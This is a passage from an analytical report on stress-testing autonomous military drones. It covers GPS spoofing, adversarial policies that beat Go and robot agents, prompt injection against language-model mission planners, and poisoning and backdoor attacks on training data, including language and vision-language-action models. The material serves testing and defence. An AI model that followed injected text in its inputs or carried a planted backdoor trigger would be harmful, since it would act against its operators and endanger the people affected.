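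The next prediction starts from the shifted estimate. If the false position moves one metre further away at every update, the discrepancy between fix and prediction grows at first and then levels off at 1/K, about 2.8 metres. From then on, each correction shifts the estimate by another metre. After 100 updates the estimate is about 98 metres wrong, and the discrepancy has never come near the limit. A real filter also estimates speed and sensor errors, which changes the numbers, but it still compares each new fix with a prediction that earlier false fixes have shifted.

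Tightening the limit causes more false alarms. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a genuine fix exceeds three times the expected discrepancy about once in 370 updates, and twice the expected discrepancy about once in 22. At one update a second, lowering the limit from three times to twice the expected discrepancy would produce a false alarm about every 22 seconds instead of every six minutes. The problem is worse in cities. In tests that GPS World describes, buildings blocked or reflected signals and caused much larger discrepancies in dense streets than in open ones, so the detection threshold had to be higher there.

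In June 2013, Bhatti and Humphreys sent false position signals to a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, shifting its displayed position slowly in one stage and faster in another. The captain steered to keep the displayed position within 200 metres of the planned track, while the yacht itself left that corridor. They later ran the recorded data through a consistency check they had designed to detect such attacks. In the slow stage, the check raised no alarm before the yacht was 200 metres off. In the faster stage, where the limit was 700 metres, it raised the alarm in time for four of the five starting times they tried. The yacht's speed log was broken, so they had to assume a constant speed. But their theory had also predicted that the check would miss about 90 percent of the worst slow attacks, because a slow false drift looks like an ocean current.

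Checking more often doesn't solve the problem of false position signals, because the false movement over a short interval is too small to stand out. If the interval is long, the attacker may reach his goal before the next check.

Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, had more success in simulation. The built-in check of ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, never detected a gradual error. A separate monitor that examined the whole sequence of discrepancies caught the error in all 20 runs at each rate they tried, with one false alarm in ten clean runs. The sequence helps because ordinary discrepancies scatter in all directions, whereas the 2.8-metre discrepancy in the example always points the same way. Wind or a badly calibrated sensor can also cause a steady discrepancy, so the monitor may do worse on a real aircraft.

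Trials therefore have to include gradual errors as well as abrupt ones, such as a 50-metre jump, which are easier to detect. The pass mark also depends on how large an undetected error the mission can tolerate. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated that, with one false alarm allowed per month, the worst attack on a ship would succeed more than 90 percent of the time if the tolerable error was 400 metres or less, and almost never if it was seven kilometres. Testers need an independent record of the true position, because the vehicle's own log contains the false one. On the yacht, a separate antenna isolated from the false signals provided this record.

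### From a wrong position to the wrong truck

Suppose two trucks stand 100 metres apart, and the reconnaissance drone has orders to photograph the eastern one. A false signal has gradually shifted the drone's estimated position 100 metres to the east. The drone finds the western truck, and its perception model correctly reports a truck and the distance to it. Adding that distance to the drone's estimated position puts the truck where the eastern one should be, so the drone photographs the wrong truck and leaves.

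As with the mislabelled truck, averaging over more images wouldn't help. The photographs also carry the eastern truck's coordinates, so the people who receive them may not notice the mistake.

An opponent can mislead a drone with false position signals without knowing its software. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) makes the same point about learned policies, since the attacker changes the signal without touching the network. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) used only false positions that the autopilot's own detection would accept, and still misled a learned system that was steering towards a goal around obstacles.

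### The Texas experiments and the Iranian claim

The best-known test on a real drone took place in June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe how their University of Texas team sent false GPS signals from a hilltop about 620 metres away to a small civilian helicopter drone. The drone was hovering under automatic control, using a filter that combined GPS, inertial sensors, a magnetometer and an altimeter. When its reported position began to move, the flight controller flew the drone the other way to correct the apparent drift.

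The drone took its height from the altimeter and ignored GPS height. But the filter used GPS vertical speed in its predictions, so a false GPS signal showing the drone climbing made it descend. A tester who had read only that "height comes from the altimeter" would have missed this.

Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) analysed such captures more fully in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*. They describe their control of the drone in the field as rudimentary and report that navigation errors caused it to crash. Shepard and colleagues likewise found that a drone was easy to crash but hard to steer precisely. The experiments showed that a flying drone can be spoofed, but they used civil signals and a receiver that is now more than a decade old, so they provide little evidence of how often spoofing would work on a current military vehicle.

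Shepard and colleagues also proposed a rule under which a navigation system would count as "spoof-resistant" if it either stayed unaffected by or detected each of four standard laboratory attacks. The rule is easy to apply, but developers could tune a system to the four known attacks. Detection is also not enough for our drone, which still has to find its way home without an operator after an alarm. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues consider the defences against GPS spoofing relatively mature, which seems too generous for slow errors. The *Survey of Security Challenges* notes that learned detectors lack representative training data and are difficult to validate in real flight.

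In December 2011, before the Texas test, Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170, a stealth reconnaissance drone flown for the CIA. *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an article in The Christian Science Monitor, reports an unnamed Iranian engineer's claim that specialists jammed the drone's radio link and then fed it false GPS positions until it landed in Iran as if at its Afghan base. A senior US official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous", and other officials blamed a malfunction.

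The experts in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* doubted that Iran could have detected a stealth aircraft, let alone imitated encrypted military signals. Most thought a fault and a rough landing more likely. The drone's condition doesn't show which account is right. Its landing gear was hidden from view, and the engineer himself said the underside was damaged because the altitude was a few metres off, so damage would fit either account. Shepard and colleagues call the hijacking claim "highly questionable", and their own success against a civilian drone 620 metres away does little to support it.

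Some experts suggested that jamming the military GPS signal might have bypassed its encryption, if the RQ-170 was programmed to fall back on civil GPS. Nobody has shown that it was, but a tester can easily check any other vehicle for this fallback by blocking the military signal and seeing which source the vehicle uses next.

### Navigating without satellites

Recent flights give some idea of how well a drone can navigate without GPS. The US Naval Postgraduate School and Rhoman Aerospace flew a ScanEagle drone for six hours off California, using cameras and inertial sensors while they simulated the loss of GPS and of the radio link. Rhoman puts the drift at under 0.5 percent of the distance flown, according to Chip.pl's *Oślepili drona nad otwartym oceanem. Sześć godzin później wynik zaskoczył* (2026). That is good for flight over water, where the camera has to track moving waves. But the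 team didn't disclose how much of the six hours the drone flew without GPS. After 20 kilometres, a drift of 0.5 percent is 100 metres, enough to mistake one of our two trucks for the other even without an opponent's interference.

Maps can stop the position error from growing. *NGPS* (2026) matches camera images to satellite pictures and reports a typical error of 2.94 metres over five sequences at heights of 60 to 150 metres. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) matches the shape of the terrain to a stored height map. On three flights it reduced the error from 8 to 5 metres, from 36 to 13 and from 31 to 10. The second result overstates the improvement because the team deliberately started the system 32 metres from its true position, but it is useful evidence that the system can recover from a wrong starting position.

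The manufacturer UAV Navigation-Grupo Oesía (2026) combines visual odometry with both kinds of map and claims an error of about 30 metres at any distance, "under favorable operational conditions". It doesn't define these conditions, so a buyer would have to test in snow, at night and over flat ground.

Some tasks don't need a map position. Eurasia Review's *US Navy Demonstrates Successful Drone Ship Landing Without GPS* describes a drone that recognised a ship by camera, predicted the deck's movement and landed on it. The Navy published no error figures and, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy drone lands on a moving ship without GPS or a pilot*, didn't name the aircraft, the ship or the date.

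These results mostly concern missing signals. The ScanEagle team simulated the loss of GPS, and on two of the three terrain-matching flights satellite reception was good enough to use as the reference for measuring accuracy. Tests in which engineers set a drone to ignore its satellite receiver don't show whether it can detect a false fix, which is the harder problem under spoofing.

### When more sensors help

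Adding sensors reduces error if their errors are independent. For n equally good sensors whose errors have correlation ρ (rho), the expected error of their average is

$$\sigma_{\text{avg}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging four sensors that each have an expected error of 3 metres reduces the error to 1.5 metres if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, and to about 2.4 metres if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 1, the error remains 3 metres. Spoofing brings ρ close to 1 for satellite receivers. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that it would affect a ship's main and backup units alike. In a majority vote, two deceived receivers would outvote one correct camera.

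Comparing the positions of several vehicles can miss an error they all share. Park and Yoo simulated a group of drones whose reported positions had all shifted by the same amount. The distances between the drones still looked right, so a published detector that relies on those distances flagged only 1.7 percent of cases, below its 5 percent false-alarm rate. Independent position references raised detection to 100 percent, but it fell to 17 percent when the references had common errors at a co-failure level of 10 percent.

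Ordinary conditions can also disable several sources together. Darkness or fog affects both visual odometry and map matching because they use the camera, which an opponent may also deceive. Terrain matching uses measured heights, so it should still work in fog. Over the sea, however, it has no hills to match, and the camera has no landmarks.

A sensor with a different weakness is more useful than another camera. New Atlas' *Quantum compass takes flight on Northrop’s Lumberjack drone* reports that Northrop Grumman's Lumberjack drone has flown with a sensor that compares small variations in the Earth's magnetic field with a map. Fog and radio jamming shouldn't affect this sensor, but the drone's own motors and electronics can. GSMinfo's *Бойовий дрон навчили літати без GPS* notes that the developers published no accuracy figure.

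Even independent sensors help little if the filter gives one of them nearly all the weight. Suppose our drone has flown without satellite signals until the expected error of its prediction has grown from 1.8 to 24 metres, raising the rejection limit to about 72 metres. When a satellite signal returns, the filter accepts a 50-metre jump that it would have rejected at the start, and gives the new fix 99 percent of the weight. That is the right response to a genuine signal but would be disastrous with a false one, so trials should include a false signal after a long outage as well as during normal reception.

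*NGPS* adjusts the weights according to how well each image matches the map, rather than relying only on assumed errors. This reduced its error by 11 percent compared with fixed weights. The method protects against poor matches, but a convincing false match would presumably get a high weight.

A model that learns from training data how to combine position sources may rely on satellite fixes and neglect the camera if the fixes were nearly always right in those data. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that sensor fusion can amplify an error instead of correcting it. A tester can look for this by gradually falsifying one source at a time and measuring how far the combined position moves with it.

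## Exploiting learned control policies, teams of vehicles and language-model planners

A drone that has correctly estimated its position and recognised a truck still has to choose its next action. If a learned policy makes that choice, an opponent may get the drone to act badly without deceiving any of its sensors.

### How a policy learns

Developers usually train a policy by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in a simulator. Each time the policy chooses an action, the simulator returns a reward, a number calculated by a formula the developers wrote. For the reconnaissance drone, they might grant a large reward for bringing back the photograph, deduct a little for each second in the air and deduct a lot for a crash. Training adjusts the weights of the policy, a neural network, to increase

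$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\Big]$$

Here π (pi) is the policy and r_t is the reward at step t. The factor γ (gamma) is slightly below 1, so early rewards count more than late ones. E is the average over the simulated missions.

That average includes only situations that arise during training. If the policy would act badly in any other situation, the mistake does not lower its reward, so training does not correct it. Developers can vary the wind or the obstacles at random, but random variation rarely produces an opponent with a plan. For this reason, they often use self-play, in which the policy trains against copies of itself or against a second policy that learns alongside it.

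Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised versions of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. In a two-sided contest, a policy at such an equilibrium has no weakness to exploit, but real self-play may never reach one. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always adapts to beat its latest opponent cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back, and never becomes harder to beat. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) describes the same problem for drones that chase each other. Even a policy that has stopped cycling has practised mostly against opponents that play much as it does, so a drone that learned to evade guards that chase it may have no sensible response to a guard that hovers in one place.

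### Observations, commands and behaviour

An opponent can falsify the policy's observations, as with the false signals that shifted the drone's estimated position 100 metres to the east. The policy then selects actions suited to a situation that doesn't exist. The opponent can also alter the commands before they reach the motors, so that the drone doesn't carry out the correct action the policy selected. Or the opponent can behave in a way the policy handles badly, without tampering with its observations or commands. Researchers call a strategy trained for this purpose an adversarial policy.

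These attacks require different kinds of access. An opponent who wants to falsify observations needs a transmitter or something to place in the scene, such as an adversarial patch. One who wants to alter commands has to get into the on-board computer. Exploiting the policy by behaviour alone requires only a person or vehicle that the drone can observe, though the opponent will usually need a copy of the policy to find out which behaviour works. A drone that passes a test against one of these attacks may still fail against the others.

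### Winning by playing badly

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for such behaviour in simulated contests between robots. In one game, a two-legged runner must cross a finish line and a blocker must stop it. Another team had trained both by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave's team froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent of the runner's training. The team could sample the runner's actions but had no access to its weights.

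The new blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, yet the runner fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for the ordinary one.

A motionless blocker and one that moved at random each won less than 1 percent of games, so strange behavior alone does not explain the runner's losses. The team then hid the blocker by replacing its position in the runner's observations with a constant. This blinded runner won 99 percent of games against the new blocker, although it lost 78 percent against the ordinary one. The runner had therefore lost to the new blocker because of what it observed, even though its observations were accurate.

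The method worked less well in other games. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the match, the trained opponent knelt in the middle of the ring. One wrestler fell over 88 percent of the time while trying to tackle it. Against two others, it won 62 and 45 percent of matches, fewer than ordinary opponents did. It also did much worse in a version with four-legged robots, where the wrestler observes 15 numbers describing its opponent's joints instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that a policy is easier to exploit when the opponent controls more of what it observes. The robots' bodies also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. If they are right, a policy that receives only another vehicle's position and speed should be harder to exploit than one that receives the whole camera image.

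These robots were rather clumsy, so their weakness might have reflected poor training. Wang and colleagues ruled out that explanation for Go by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, which plays far better than any human. They could run its network on any position but couldn't read its weights. They trained an opponent with about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, and 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million.

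The opponent plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent until just before the capture, so the estimate gives no useful warning.

Other programs have the same weakness, but the trained opponent rarely exploited it, winning only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. After studying the game records, a Go expert on the team played without a computer's help and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team didn't run. He also beat Leela Zero. A low win rate against a second model therefore doesn't prove that the model is safe, because a person may understand the trick and adapt it.

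Exploitability is the most that any opponent could gain from a policy's weaknesses:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\alpha}\, u(\alpha, \pi) - v$$

Here u(α, π) is the average result of opponent α against policy π, and v is the result the opponent could secure against perfect play. If perfect play gives each side half the wins, an opponent who wins 97 percent of the time against π shows that the exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. A better opponent might show that it is higher, just as an untried strategy might lower the minimum in the mission formula.

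### Attempts to repair the Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original opponent soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games using a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair again with more than twice as much of the special training, and also tested two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training a new opponent and teaching the program to beat it. In the other, they built a program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the usual type caused the ring problem. After each repair, they trained new opponents against the finished program.

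| Repair | New opponent's method | Positions examined per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Tricks the program into giving away stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, opponent from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, opponent trained separately | 512 | 81% |
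| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same separately trained opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the opponents it had trained against, so a tester who reused those opponents would have passed it. The separately trained opponent needed less than 5 percent of the program's training compute to win 81 percent of its games against the program.

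The repairs did increase the computing needed for an attack, and letting the program look further ahead sometimes helped a great deal. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, so defending against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually be enough. The bottleneck was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as the defence over the nine rounds.

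Later studies report some progress in much smaller games. *GARIP* (2026) changes self-play by pulling the policy towards a running average of its earlier versions, then measures exploitability by training a new opponent against the frozen policy. In a simple coin-collecting game, it scored −11.29 (lower is better), compared with +7.83 for a method that pulls the policy towards a fixed reference. An existing method, R-NaD, did almost as well at −11.07.

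The results on larger games are less encouraging. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied an opponent who removes some of a policy's available actions, mainly in poker. The opponent's advantage over random removal rose from 2.2-fold in a game with 50 states to 4.8-fold in one with 5,531, and further training didn't help the victims recover. A ground robot could face a similar problem if an opponent blocks the roads it relies on most, so a test that blocks roads at random would be too easy.

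### From board games to vehicles

These win rates do not predict how often a vehicle would fail. Go has exact rules and no physical disturbances such as wind, and an attacker can play millions of games against a perfect copy of the victim. To practise against a drone, an attacker needs its policy and a simulator that reproduces its flight. A carefully timed sequence of moves may fail when both vehicles have inertia and noisy sensors. Gleave and colleagues used only simulated robots, so their results don't show whether such behaviour would work outdoors.

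Other differences favour the attacker. Go programs became harder to beat when they examined more positions, but a small drone has little computing power to spare for looking ahead. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally freeze a policy once they have validated it. An opponent who recovers the policy from a crashed drone can practise against the same version that will be used on the next mission.

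Tseng and colleagues argue that if superhuman programs aren't robust in a game as well defined as Go, robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended real applications. That is plausible for a policy with a broad task, but developers can give a vehicle's policy a narrow task and add a simple safety monitor (run-time assurance), which a Go program doesn't have. The testing method applies to vehicles more reliably than the numerical results from Go do. Testers freeze the policy, train a new opponent against it, and repeat this after every repair.

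Some developers already train drones against a wide range of opponents. *AgilePE* (2026) describes drones that learned to chase and evade by playing against a pool of earlier policies, then used those skills in real flights. It reports robust behaviour under sensor noise, aerodynamic disturbances and changing surroundings, which are mostly matters of natural robustness. To measure adversarial robustness, a tester would also need an opponent trained specifically to beat the finished policy.

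### Defences tested on simulated drones

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, studied false observations. Their simulated drone has to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles, while an attacker who knows its policy falsifies what it observes. They trained several policies alongside an adversary that controlled between 10 and 40 percent of each action:

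$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{agent}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{adv}}$$

Here α is the adversary's share. No single policy was best at every attack strength, so Panda and Guo added a program that switches between them. It records how well each policy has performed, uses that record to draw a random score for each policy, and selects the one with the highest score. It gradually gives older results less weight, so its choice can change when the attack changes.

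In 100 simulated missions, the switching method produced about 5 percent more conflict-free paths than one established form of robust training and about 10 percent more than another. With so few missions, the 5 percent gap could easily be due to chance. The switching also depends on comparing the drone's value estimates for true and falsified observations. This is possible in a simulator, but a drone under attack has only the falsified observations.

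Panda and Guo call their method "antifragile", meaning that it improves under attack. According to their theorem, the expected reward is still rising as time goes to infinity. But a program that switches among a fixed set of policies can do no better than the best of them, so the improvement must level off.

In *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026), a quadcopter flies to a series of waypoints while an attacker adds errors to one or more of its four commands: pitch, roll, thrust and gain (which scales its speed). ASGARD places a small neural network, the monitor, between the policy and the motors to correct each command. In training, a "teacher" version of the system receives full information about the attack. A "student" version then learns to reproduce the teacher's corrections from the drone's recent motion and commands, the only information it will have in flight.

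When its training included all the attacks, ASGARD completed an average of 95 percent of missions with one command under attack, with no crashes. An earlier defence, ARMOR, completed about 50 percent. With all four commands under attack, ASGARD completed 67 percent and ARMOR completed none.

In a harder test, Salehi and Pattabiraman trained both systems only on pitch attacks, then attacked the other commands. ARMOR finished 49 percent of missions and crashed in 35 percent, while ASGARD finished 77 percent and crashed in 7 percent. Most of the remaining missions ran out of time.

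| Command under attack | ARMOR finished | ARMOR crashed | ASGARD finished | ASGARD crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 18% | 81% | 80% | 12% |
| Thrust | 50% | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Gain | 80% | 15% | 91% | 5% |

About three quarters of ASGARD's lead in finished missions comes from roll attacks. The attacks were new only in targeting a different command, and they still worked by adding an error. Generalisation was also uneven. After training on gain alone, ASGARD finished 96 percent of missions under thrust attacks but only 44 percent under pitch attacks.

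ARMOR is designed to withstand false sensor readings and can't correct a command after the policy issues it. The comparison therefore shows that a correction step helps against altered commands, but gives little evidence of which system is better overall. All the tests used one model of quadcopter in a simulator, with no hardware. Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that the attacker can overwrite commands but can't alter the policy or the monitor, which are stored in read-only memory. A tester would have to check that assumption on the real computer, including whether an attacker can change a command after the monitor corrects it.

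### When vehicles share what they observe

A team of drones can search a site faster than a single drone and can continue after losing a member. Because the drones share observations and divide up the work, one drone's error can affect the others.

Suppose four drones estimate a truck's position, and one of them always reports it 40 metres too far east. After each exchange, the other three adopt the average of all four reports. If they make no new observations of their own, their error after k exchanges is

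$$e_k = 40\,\Big(1 - \big(\tfrac{3}{4}\big)^k\Big)$$

The error is 10 metres after one exchange, about 31 after five and about 38 after ten. The three drones that were correct at first have come to agree with the wrong one because it never changes its report. If each of them instead gives half the weight to its own fresh, correct observation, the error settles at 8 metres. Sharing is therefore most dangerous when the other drones can't see the truck themselves, which is also when they most need the shared report.

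*AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026), an AAAI symposium paper, argues that an intelligent opponent could break up a team without making any member malfunction. Each vehicle acts on its own picture of the surroundings and on assumptions about what the others will do. Designers generally expect errors to be random and to average out, but an opponent could introduce small, plausible errors when the team is replanning, handing over a task or deciding who gives way. Two drones might then search the same area and leave another unsearched, although each acts correctly on the information it has. If the vehicles learn from the results, they may adapt to the false picture and become even less coordinated.

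The argument is coherent, and it identifies failures that tests of single vehicles would miss. But Imani and Lan report no experiments, so we can't tell from their paper how often a team would fail or how large the errors would have to be. The attack they describe would also be difficult, because the opponent would need to know when the team is replanning and to fool several vehicles in compatible ways with his false information.

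Simulation results support parts of this argument. Park and Yoo showed that comparing drones in a team can miss a position error they all share. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained outside agents to disrupt other agents' learned policies in multi-agent simulations. Retraining the victims against three of these outside agents did not converge, and the victims also performed worse when they weren't under attack. An existing defence worked when one attacker competed directly with one victim, but only if the defender already knew the attacker. These simulations concern disruptive behaviour and don't test how false observations spread through shared messages.

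Testers can check for the failures that Imani and Lan describe by recording each vehicle's estimate of the situation and its assigned task, then comparing these records across vehicles and with the ground truth. Mission-level measures of the team, such as unsearched areas, duplicated work and near-collisions, can reveal a problem even when every vehicle passes its own checks.

### Planners built on language models

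A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually performs one narrow task. Some developers instead use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, to turn a written order into a plan. Vision-language models also accept images, so they can take the scene into account.

The start-up Scout AI demonstrated such a system at an undisclosed site in central California. Jacobs relays Wired's account of the test in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. Someone entered a command into Scout's software. A model with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, made a plan and passed tasks to models with about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and its drones. The smaller models instructed the software that drove and flew the vehicles. Without further human intervention, the ground vehicle drove to its waypoint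 and released the drones, and one of them destroyed an unarmed test truck with an explosive charge.

Even the smaller models are large for a drone. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 5 gigabytes, several hundred times as much as Scaleout's detector. GovAI conclude that general-purpose models are still too slow for many fast drone tasks and haven't yet been shown to perform reliably under variable conditions. Scout AI expected to need at least another year of development. As with the ALMA demonstration, the evidence is a single success with no reported attempt to deceive the system.

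Errors can also start at any stage in a chain of models. If each of three stages is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right about 86 percent of the time. A later stage may be unable to detect an earlier mistake, because an order to search the wrong road can be as clear and well formed as an order to search the right one. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official quoted by Jacobs, says it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably and securely.

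Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text or objects in the scene can act as instructions. This happens because a language model receives its orders and its information about the world through the same input and doesn't reliably separate them. Ordinary detectors don't have this weakness, since they can misidentify a sign but can't follow instructions written on it.

*GPT-Red* (2026) measured resistance to injected instructions in general-purpose language models. The researchers trained an attacking model and several defending models against each other, much as in the nine rounds of Go. The defenders' resistance rose almost steadily on tests not used in training. When the researchers trained only the attacker, its attacks worked mainly on the model it had practised against. A planner that withstands attacks developed for another model may therefore still fail against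 attacks developed for it.

The improvement is encouraging, but a test kept out of training is less demanding than a new attacker trained against the finished model. The Go repairs failed against attackers trained this way. The results also come from general models, so they don't provide a failure rate for a vehicle that reads its surroundings through a camera.

GovAI recommends that the Pentagon develop evaluations of whether autonomous systems meet human decision-making standards under harsh real-world conditions. For a language-model planner, the evaluation should cover the orders passed between models as well as the vehicle's movements. A tester can run the same mission with and without irrelevant writing in view and compare the orders, because a changed order is a fault even if the vehicle still reaches the right truck.

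## Tampering with training data and models

The attacks described so far require the opponent to find a weakness in a finished model. An opponent who can reach the training data or the model file beforehand can create the weakness himself.

### From field recordings to the vehicle

DARPA's slides for its SABER programme include a diagram of how a military builds and updates a battlefield model, with eight points where an opponent could interfere. DARPA's call for proposals applies a version of this diagram to a drone with several sensors and an object detector, much like our reconnaissance drone.

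| Point | What the opponent does | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arranges the scene so that sensors record misleading training data | Training |
| 2 | Manipulates the sensors directly | Training or use |
| 3 | Corrupts the data on the way from the sensors to storage | Training |
| 4 | Enters the database and alters the data | Training |
| 5 | Alters the model itself | The finished model |
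| 6 | Degrades the data that the working model receives | Use |
| 7 | Probes the model to learn about it or to recreate its training data | Later attacks |
| 8 | Shows the model a backdoor's trigger or an adversarial patch | Use |

The training chain starts with recordings from the field. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training military models, collects images from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on these data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month, so a single planted error could spread widely. An opponent can tamper with the data at this stage without breaking into the platform, because many of the images show his own troops and vehicles, whose appearance he can change.

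People, some of whom may work for a supplier, then select and label the recordings. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that an outside company, Enabled Intelligence, will use 500,000 hours of drone footage to train models. One person would need 57 years to watch it all without a break, so a buyer can check only a small sample of a supplier's labels.

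Developers often start training from a model that someone else has trained on public images. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all such material. Some public datasets are spread over many web servers, and whoever takes over an expired web address can change the images stored there. Security researchers at Wiz found faults in the AI platforms of SAP and Hugging Face that gave them access to other customers' private models. Insiders can also sabotage model training, as an intern at ByteDance did, according to Chinese press reports.

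Finally, the developers package the model and send it to the vehicle. An attacker who can replace the model file at this stage doesn't need to poison the training data.

Reese and colleagues searched public model collections and report finding no hidden triggers so far. This is somewhat reassuring, but a backdoor that works as intended is hard to notice, and the search did not include military models.

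### Poisoning, backdoors and theft

Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something harmful. The crudest kind makes the model worse everywhere, which an ordinary test on images not used in training will reveal. DARPA gives a subtler example in which an intruder manipulates the retraining data so that the model gets worse in one environment but still does well on test ranges.

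Suppose 2 percent of the test images show snow, and poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on them from 95 to 20 percent. The overall score drops by only 1.5 points, which testers could easily mistake for normal variation between versions. Scoring each environment separately would reveal the problem if they had enough images of snow.

A backdoor confines the failure to images that contain a trigger. As an illustration, with invented figures, take a model that is right on 95 percent of 10,000 test images but misses every truck with a small chequered flag on its roof. If a share q of the test images contains the flag, the score is

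$$\text{score} = (1-q)\,a + q\,b$$

where a is the accuracy on images without the flag and b the accuracy on images with it. No test image shows the flag, so q is 0 and the score is 95 percent, whatever the value of b. Ten times as many images from the same source would give the same result.

Testers could add possible triggers to the images, but they would have to guess what to add. A square of ten by ten cells, each black or white, allows about 10³⁰ patterns, even at a fixed size and position. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a US study on testing Air Force AI, calls testing against all possible triggers "intractable". However, a pattern similar to the trigger often activates the backdoor too, and some detection methods rely on this.

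A trigger can be simpler than an adversarial patch because the model has learned to respond to it. *BadDet+* (2026) lists studies on object detectors in which the trigger was a T-shirt or a basketball. It also cites evidence that triggers pasted digitally into images transfer poorly to the physical world. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes research on backdoors in object detectors as still at an early stage. The evidence that backdoors work is therefore much stronger for stored images than for a real truck in a field.

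Theft leaves the model unchanged but makes later attacks easier. The umbrella patterns worked far better on the models they were computed for than on others, so a stolen copy can be very valuable to an opponent. With stolen training data, the opponent can train a similar model to practise on and look for gaps in the data, such as a lack of images from freezing weather. Even without breaking in, the opponent may be able to reconstruct some of the training data by sending the model many inputs and studying its outputs. The National Academies call this an inversion attack.

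Keeping a model secret gives less protection against poisoning. *State Backdoor* (2026), a study of robot models, computed its triggers on substitutes for the model under attack. The triggers' success rates differed by less than 5 percent between substitutes. An attacker who can plant training data may therefore not need to steal the model first.

### How little poisoned data is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch. The researchers planted documents in the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.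 For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

Other studies report the share of training data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about images. With 1 percent of the training data poisoned, three kinds of trigger worked in 57 to 100 percent of cases. With 0.1 percent poisoned, none worked. The size of the training set stayed the same, so the experiment can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters.

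Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), poisoning 1 percent of the recorded demonstrations made such models carry out the attacker's chosen behaviour in 78.2 percent of cases, compared with 15.5 percent for the best earlier method. *State Backdoor* exceeded 90 percent on a smaller model of this type, but with 10 percent of the data poisoned. The two studies used different models and measured success differently, so the figures don't show which attack is stronger.

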